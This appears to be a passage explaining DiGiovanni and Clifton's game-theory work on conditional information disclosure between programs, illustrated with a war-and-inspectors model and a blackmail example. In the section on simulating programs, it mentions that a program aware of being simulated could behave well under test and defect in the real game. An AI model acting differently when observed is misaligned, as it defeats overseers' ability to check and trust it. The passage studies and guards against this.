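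A numerical example shows why the second country might keep the inspectors out. Suppose the territory is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by going to war, and a strong army wins 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. A strong second country then expects 0.7 from fighting, and a weak one 0.1. Unless the first country thinks the army is at least 75% likely to be strong, its best offer is about 0.1, which a strong second country rejects and goes to war. If inspectors confirmed that the army was strong, the offer would rise to about 0.7. But if the second country would lose 0.3 from an attack on the weak point, it would be left with 0.4, so it prefers war, from which it expects 0.7.

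DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a device that reads the other devices before it decides what to disclose and how to act. The second country's device can admit the inspectors only if the first country's device is committed to an agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. With a split of 0.8 to 0.2, each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the other players punish any player who submits a different device. They also withhold their private information from that player, who might otherwise use it to soften the punishment.

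They prove another folk theorem for these games. A feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if every player, whatever their private information, gets at least what they could expect under punishment. Earlier work by Françoise Forges, in which players couldn't prove their private information, also required that nobody could gain by lying about it. Verifiable disclosure removes that requirement, so more outcomes can be equilibria, including efficient ones like the peaceful split.

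DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's simulating programs to this setting. A deviator can gain only a little by exploiting the programs' occasional unchecked cooperation. If the highest payoff is 100 and the programs skip the check 1% of the time, the deviator gains at most about 2. The programs have no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program with that information could behave well in simulations and then defect in the real game.

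Sharing the source code might give away the private facts before any condition is met. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping an agent's strategy code separate from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full and report only what their devices agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents. Both ideas require far more transparency than DiGiovanni and Clifton think current AI systems have.

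A refuser could use this kind of separation to hide her worst fear from the Baron while showing him that she never pays. The separation doesn't help a Countess who gives in to the commitments she reads, because the devices must read one another's commitments before deciding what to disclose.

The theorem also implies that some worse outcomes are stable. Suppose the Countess can pay 50 if she is rich and 10 if she is poor. Only she knows which she is, and exposure would cost her 100 either way. If she has no way to prove her wealth, a rich Countess can claim to be poor and pay 10. With conditional disclosure, in one equilibrium the Baron's device reveals the affair unless her device discloses her wealth and pays all she can, so a rich Countess loses 50. In another equilibrium, he stays silent, and she discloses nothing and pays nothing.
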